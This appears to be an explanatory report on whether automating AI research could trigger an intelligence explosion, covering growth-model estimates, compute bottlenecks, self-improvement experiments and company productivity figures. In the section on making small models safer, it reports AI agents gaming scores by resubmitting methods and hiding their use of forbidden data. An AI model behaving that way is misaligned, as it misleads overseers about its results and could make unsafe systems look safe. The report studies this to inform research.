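Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for five kinds of software in 2024. Epoch AI, which published the work, gives most weight to the estimate for the chess program Stockfish in its summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Stockfish's developers test each proposed change and record how many Elo points it adds. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests as the research input. They converted the Elo points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, so they did not have to assume that Elo points measure progress fairly. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is possible but not likely.

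The estimates for the other four fields rest on much less data, only the average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people who had published relevant papers. With one average per field, nobody can check whether the growth law fits the data. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1.

In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that their central estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges for vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, but the range for language models lies just above 1.

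The table compares these results with estimates for hardware and the American economy. Several of the figures come from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Each range covers either 90 or 95 per cent of the probability.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | | Epoch AI |
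| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| AI at leading laboratories | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within set limits) | 1.1 | | Forethought |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision, 2024 estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning, 2024 estimate | 1.6 | | Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning, 2025 estimate | | 0.38–2.71 | Chan and colleagues |
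| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | | Forethought |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | 5 | | Forethought |
| Computer hardware | 7 | | Forethought |

Most of the estimates for AI software are well above the figure for the economy and well below those for hardware. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, an r of 1.4 means that each doubling takes about 64 per cent more work than the last. Problems in AI software therefore seem to get harder, but much more slowly than problems in the economy as a whole.

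Hardware's higher r never set off an explosion by itself, because people did most of the work of designing chips.

### How fast progress might become

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast progress would be after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

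A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because duplicated work should keep λ below 1. The data determine the ratio of λ to β much more precisely than either number alone, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up in the calculation by Chan and colleagues would take almost four years instead of a year and a half.

Progress could also be rapid for a while if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but AI software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

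A more detailed forecast comes from a simulation by Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine that an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's computing power stays fixed from then on. Three quantities largely determine the result:

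- The initial speed-up from the new workforce is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8.
- At the start, r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, and r falls steadily towards zero as it approaches them.

The median of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement, because the adjustments used to reach it move r up and down by much more than the distance between 1.2 and the threshold. Davidson and Houlden start with the 2024 estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI systems more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main stage of training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy improvements at new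 scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before AI can take over the research.

The simulation gives a probability of about 60 per cent that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about 20 per cent for at least ten years. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of extra computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of that progress, so three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software improvements. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and possibly more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI.

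That upper limit follows almost directly from their assumption about how much software can improve. They count each tenfold gain as one year of progress, so if at most 16 tenfold gains remain, software can't deliver 30 years of progress, however fast it improves. To estimate how many gains remain, they compared the computing used to train a future AI system with the computing a human brain does while a person grows up, then guessed how much better an ideal learner could be than a brain. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty. The largest historical gain in training efficiency they cite is about a hundredfold over three years.

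Tadepalli estimates both conditions in his model and reaches a similarly uncertain result. His r of 1.07 is the estimate for the efficiency condition. For the other condition, how quickly AI takes over human tasks, he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures software tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length at which AI succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people.

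After he removes the share of this progress that came from extra computing power, his central estimate for the task condition is 3.45. Any value above 1 meets the condition. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence.

### Problems with the measurements

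Nobody has measured the growth of algorithmic efficiency precisely. For language models, the error ranges of the various estimates together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's work in 2024 put the rate at about threefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he guesses about tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. For the same growth in research effort, the tenfold rate implies a value of r roughly twice as high as the threefold rate does.

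Research input is also hard to measure. Counting authors in one field leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a type of connection between layers that computer vision research made popular. Counting the staff of one company leaves out what it learns from universities and competitors. If research elsewhere has grown more slowly than at the leading companies, total input has grown more slowly than those companies' staff, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

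The measure of efficiency often doesn't match the model either. In the simplest model, greater efficiency means that the same chips can run more AI researchers. But the estimates for computer vision measure how much computing power it takes to train a system, and those for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Halving the computing power needed to train a system may not reduce the computing power needed to run it. The computing power saved could be used to train a more capable system instead, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many extra researchers that gain in capability would be worth.

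A more serious problem is that researchers and computing power grew together. If the extra computing power produced much of the progress, a calculation that counts only researchers overstates their contribution. Self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips would then be slower than we would predict from r.

Ho and Whitfill tested this with a second calculation that counts both computing and staff. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff grew about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. The combined input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. This puts r at about 0.96.

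That figure applies to a company that increases both labour and computing power. If AI systems supplied more labour while the company's computing power stayed fixed, only labour's one-third weight would count, and the effective r would fall to about 0.32. This assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, meaning that labour can replace computing power to a moderate degree. The same correction would bring all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1, including the one for language models.

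One of the most important disagreements about r is how much to reduce it when computing power for experiments is fixed. Davidson and Houlden reduced it by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If they had reduced it by two-thirds and kept their other adjustments, their median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. They argue that the most important experiments need about as much computing power as training the best models, and that companies couldn't run more of these experiments even when computing power was growing, because the models grew too.

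### Progress that depends on scale

Extra computing power may also make old discoveries more valuable. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho describes *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers commonly used before transformers. With small training runs of about 10^15 calculations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power as the transformer to perform equally well. With runs about 30 times larger, it needed 26 times as much. If the trend continued to 10^23 calculations, it would need more than 20,000 times as much.

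A laboratory that moved from the smaller of those runs to the larger would therefore record a fourfold gain in efficiency without discovering anything new. Most of the total gain in the study came from only two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. With a fixed stock of chips, gains of this kind would stop growing, and researchers would have to keep finding new improvements to replace them.

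This result is a good reason to think that past data overstate r, but it doesn't show by how much. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used about 10^18 calculations, so the figure of 20,000 depends on the trend continuing over a further 100,000-fold increase in calculations. AI researchers might also find improvements that work well at every scale, but Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and confirm.

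Ho thinks that better training data explains much of the rest. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that differences between the two models' designs could explain such a large gain. Over the same period, developers replaced much of their raw web text with data they had filtered, commissioned or generated with other AI systems.

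Some of these gains are overstated. In a method called distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took only 3 per cent as much computing power to train. The implied 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the computing power used to train the larger model. Distillation can reproduce existing abilities with little additional computing power, but it does much less to create new ones.

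The importance of data could make r lower or higher for AI researchers. If progress depended on large numbers of human experts writing examples, automating the work of algorithm designers would achieve less than the models predict. But AI systems can filter data, write practice problems and check the answers, and better data may make larger training runs unnecessary. Ho thinks the bottlenecks make an explosion less likely than he used to believe, but don't rule it out.

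### Can more researchers replace computing power?

The effect of fixed computing power depends on σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024 but include only 27 yearly observations, because some of the companies are much younger than others.

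Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu looked at how strongly the companies responded. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use twice as much computing power per researcher if σ is 1, and four times as much if σ is 2. If σ is 0, it will keep the same mix, because neither input can replace the other.

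Their main estimate of σ was 2.58, so the companies would use about six times as much computing power per researcher after such a change. If this is right, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Progress would then accelerate if r is above 1, as in the usual condition.

Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result when they assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the models a company is training. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of this size became more expensive, even compared with wages. Using the number of these experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

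With σ at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion. An explosion would then require β to be below zero, meaning that discoveries get easier as the technology advances. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

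Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, even though it is one of the two inputs in the second calculation. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. They also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their staff counts include people who don't do research.

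The main estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in their model the two values lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is plausible.

A σ below 1 would still allow a large temporary speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast if σ is about 0.83, but only twice as fast if σ is 0.5. How severe the bottleneck is therefore matters about as much as whether σ is above or below 1.

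### Experiments that could settle the dispute

More analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to separate the effects of researchers, chips and data, because all three grew together. Ho and Whitfill have therefore called for experiments that change one at a time.

A company could randomly assign similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare how many useful improvements they find. The competing views predict clearly different results. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, guessed that with a tenth of their computing power they would make progress 40 per cent more slowly. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, and no work is duplicated, progress should slow by almost 80 per cent. For a fair test, the experiment would need to run long enough for the teams to change how they work,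 and the company would have to check that their improvements also help large models.

Researchers could test that last point separately by taking many improvements found in small training runs and trying them in progressively larger ones. If most still worked, AI researchers could rely on small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would hold them back much less. If most failed, the pessimistic result from Whitfill and Wu would become more convincing.

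Researchers could separate the effects of data and algorithms by training models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. If old algorithms with new data performed almost as well as the latest models, then most past progress came from data, and r would depend on how well AI systems can produce better data for themselves.

Better measurement would help even without new experiments. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all his other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. AI companies already have much of the necessary information, including how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report it.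 The largest experiments would also depend on these companies, since few other organizations could afford a single training run of that size.

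## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Few organizations could afford to test self-improvement on a leading AI model, but researchers have begun to test parts of the process on a small scale. In these experiments, AI agents rewrite an agent's code, speed up the training of a small model, or make small models safer. The agents do well when a computer can score each attempt quickly. No experiment has yet shown that an improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

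### A criterion for self-improvement

Experiments could directly apply Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement, which requires each system in a series to achieve the next gain with fewer resources than its predecessor used, or a bigger gain with the same resources.

Suppose an AI system uses 100 hours of computing to make itself 10 per cent more efficient. If the new system needs only 80 hours to gain another 10 per cent, and the one after that needs 64, the systems meet the criterion. If the new system needs 120 hours instead, they fail it, even though each system is more efficient than the last.

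With a fixed stock of chips, this is the same as the condition for acceleration in the growth models. If each doubling of efficiency takes less computing than the one before, the same chips finish each doubling sooner than the last. An experiment could therefore test for acceleration without estimating λ or β, but it would have to follow the loop for several rounds, with each improved system making the next improvement.

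### An agent that rewrites agent code

The company Weco AI has come closest to such an experiment. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², which improves a research agent by rewriting the agent's code.

A research agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called a harness. The harness controls what information the model receives, which earlier attempts it builds on and which solution it submits. AIDE² changes only the harness. An outer agent reads the harness's code and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent then works on a set of AI research tasks, such as training a model to make accurate predictions, with a fixed budget for each. AIDE² grades the solutions on hidden data and keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. Each new rewrite starts from the best version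 so far.

The main run lasted eight days. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Improvements became rarer, with five among the first 50 rewrites and two among the other 49. Noise may explain part of this, because a version that gets a high grade by luck is hard for later versions to beat. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

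Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Best agent at proposal 47 | Best agent at proposal 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
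| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains clearly carried over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. But nearly all of the gains on these new tasks came from the first 47 proposals. After that, only the programming score rose by more than the likely error.

The rewrites suggest why. The original agent put its whole history of attempts into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget can pay for more attempts, but a developer can make a saving like this only once. The final agent also tried several strategies in parallel, whereas the original always refined its best solution.

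The underlying models stayed the same throughout. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the research tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites. A better harness can make fuller use of a model's abilities but can't keep adding to them, so these gains could easily level off.

That ceiling may still be fairly high. With a larger budget on the programming benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. The comparison somewhat favours the final harness, because 48 runs with the original stopped early when their prompts became too long. On the machine-learning competitions, the final harness did not measurably improve Fable 5's results.

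AIDE²'s main run couldn't meet Sunehag's criterion because Weco's own agent, rather than the improved agents, proposed all 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an *ignition test*, in which the best agent from the first 50 proposals proposed rewrites of its own code. For comparison, Weco's agent proposed rewrites of the same code. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps.

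The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied widely, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The improved agent had matched or beaten Weco's on all four outside benchmarks, but doing better at research tasks did not clearly make it better at improving research agents.

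### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that it matters for today's AI agents which improvements researchers have already found, because the agents can find some kinds but not others. They compare an agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The growth law leaves out this difference between improvements because it represents the level of technology with a single number.

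Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 40 of them. For every $100 spent, the robot finds half of the remaining apples within its reach, while a person finds a tenth of all the remaining apples. If each starts with a full tree, they pick:

| Total spending | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | 10 |
| $200 | 30 | 19 |
| $300 | 35 | 27 |
| $400 | 38 | 34 |
| $500 | 39 | 41 |
| $1,000 | 40 | 65 |

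The robot yields more apples than the person until spending on each reaches between $400 and $500. Spending a second $500 on the robot yields only about one more apple, compared with 24 for the person. So even if one run of an agent is worth a week of a researcher's time, two runs may not be worth two weeks.

The cheapest plan is to use the robot for the first $200 and then switch to a person, because the next $100 would get five apples from the robot or seven from a person. The person then finds a tenth of the remaining apples for each $100, as before. The robot therefore brings a one-time jump in progress without permanently raising the pace, and a taller robot would bring another jump.

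In general, if s is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and a and h measure the robot's and the person's effort, then:

share of apples left = s × e^(−a−h) + (1−s) × e^(−h)

More robot effort can shrink the first term to nothing but never affects the second.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider robots that grow taller as they collect apples, which represents AI agents improving the next generation of agents. Suppose each apple makes the next robot one centimetre taller. If each extra centimetre brings more than one new apple within reach, every robot grows by more than the last, and the process sustains itself. If it brings less than one, the gains shrink. The number of new apples per centimetre is Yudkowsky's k in another form. It depends on how many easy improvements remain just beyond the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured.

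The evidence available in spring 2026 fitted the model well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training roughly 11 per cent faster, but most were adjustments to existing settings. Cunningham and Shetty contrast such changes with Muon, a training method invented by a person, which cut the training time of a similar program by 21 per cent. They also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI had solved the easiest of a long list of open problems and that the next big advance in models might solve a few more. The proofs of October and November went far beyond that. They are compatible with the model, since new systems can have higher limits, but an agent's limit may be a poor guide to its successor's limit a few months later.

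### The expenditure horizon

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) applies this idea to real agents. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement, which is a little under $500 in the apple example. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR measured how much human work it takes to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record from its code. It concluded that making training 1 per cent faster took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

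That cost stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β of about zero. This would be an unusually clear case of a problem not getting harder, but METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range. The contributors it interviewed said that ideas were getting harder to find, but that their tools and intuitions had improved enough to compensate. Earlier in the contest, when people mostly brought in known techniques, a 1 per cent gain had cost only about $200. The hour estimates are also rough and leave out most of the research that contributors borrowed from elsewhere.

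METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. The two oldest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, as much as one or two typical human contributions. The older models stopped finding gains after spending little, while the newer ones still found them after spending thousands of dollars. Each time the newer models' spending doubled, it added only about as much improvement as the previous doubling.

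The horizons depend heavily on what a 1 per cent gain costs people. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The 1.5 per cent gain is more reliable, but the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of it came from changes worth adopting. The rest came from tricks that worked only for this contest, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target.

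These runs may also understate what agents can do. Experiments took 70 to 90 per cent of most budgets, and METR thinks the agents ran them inefficiently. The starting program already contained some improvements that AI had found, so fewer easy ones remained. Stronger models have come out since. In a separate note, METR (2026) suggests that new models often reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost. If an agent's returns stopped falling faster than a person's, the two sets of returns might never cross, and the agent would have no expenditure horizon.

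The speedrun doesn't test Sunehag's criterion, since the agents were speeding up the training of a small model that could not do research itself. Horizons rose from one generation of agents to the next, but people did much of the work of building those agents, so the rise doesn't show that AI systems were making their successors' improvements easier to achieve.

### Making small models safer

Compared with people, AI agents have done better on problems with more room for improvement. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each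 attempt trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

The agents reduced all ten failures. The share of the gap to a perfect score that they closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

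For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took about six hours on average to do so. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, for example, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

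The contest was unequal because the agents could test a method, see its score and try again, whereas the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' result is also biased upwards because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. That is too little to explain the gap on deception, but the study can't show how the researchers would have done with the same chance to experiment.

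In a further test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. The agents seem to need little human guidance when experiments require so few resources.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found something similar. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct answers. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

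Agents can also raise a score without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when a problem has no reliable score, such errors could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent intended to mislead them.

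Most of this work was on models far weaker than the agents doing the research, so it couldn't show a system improving its own successor. In one early trial that came closer, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how to train an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model nearly matched the released model's scores on the ten failures. But these scores measure behaviour, so they can't show whether Opus 4.8 became better at research.

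### Choosing what to work on

Agents that can test 150 ideas in two days don't need to know in advance which will work. But when a single experiment takes weeks or costs millions of dollars, researchers have to pick good ideas before they see any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77 per cent of the time.

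The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. All the other models that Baig and colleagues tested scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other kinds of work. These models were released over about ten months, so general progress in AI during that time brought no clear improvement on this test.

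More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored only 48 per cent when it reasoned least. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the more direct answer even though they were instructed not to. Part of the low score may therefore come from a habit that developers could correct.

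The human figure of 77 per cent describes unusually clear cases, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before discussion and selection. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had about ten minutes for each proposal, and objected that the models had no web search and used little text to reason. That may be too little for either people or models to form a considered view.

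More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. The researchers' preferences may be a poor guide to success, since human ideas gave the agents no advantage in the study by Chen and colleagues. A stronger test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and check whether the researchers or the models predicted the results better. This would cost much more than collecting opinions, but it would show whether AI agents lack judgement or merely disagree with people.

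## Company reports and expert forecasts

The companies that build leading AI models have handed much of their research work to those models, and some now publish figures on the results. These figures cover far larger projects than the experiments do, but they are mostly about code, computing power and employees' impressions, none of which directly measures progress.

### What the companies report

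Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted that May. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was about to announce. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI.

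Anthropic also tested research judgement. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher's choice had led to a detour, and had AI models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

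The test favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose poorly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models made the better choice only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in ten leads to a detour, a model with these scores would make the better choice in about 24 per cent of all decisions. It would reach 50 per cent only if about two decisions in three led to detours.

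Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and they had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

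In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. The rise shows that OpenAI came to consider these agents worth far more of its computing, but not how much research they produced.

### Why code and self-reports overstate research output

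People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI for. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had actually made them about 20 per cent slower.

The slowdown finding is now out of date because the models have improved so much. METR (2026) tried to measure the effect of newer tools in the same way, but more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those programmers probably gained the most from AI, so the new data would understate the benefit. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it no longer has a reliable measurement of the effect.

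METR turned to a survey instead. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) reports that 349 technical workers estimated a median speed-up of 3-fold, but a median rise of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold in the value of their work. Respondents put the rise in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

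Speed and value differ because AI lets people do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of work.

Lines of code have the same problem, and AI may also write more lines to do the same job. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, is 1, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive.

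This result is nearly the same for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If σ is low, other work is a serious bottleneck, and researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free much of their time for the other work. If σ is high, they would spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

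The quality of the code matters more. In METR's trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise should be adjusted to about 4.4-fold, and researchers are only about 2.1 times as productive. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5, although other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

AI progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because research also needs computing power. Kwa gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power the remaining 0.45. With those weights, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about fivefold for that doubling. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the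 gain it observed, or about 40-fold. That estimate implies that computing power is a very severe bottleneck, and Redwood Research is right to doubt it without better evidence.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI can speed up research without making progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated in September 2026 how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many AI benchmarks into one score. Progress accelerates with no growth in staff or chips if:

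returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The last quantity is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. They infer this from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise scores in the same way. The gain needed per point is therefore:

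1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

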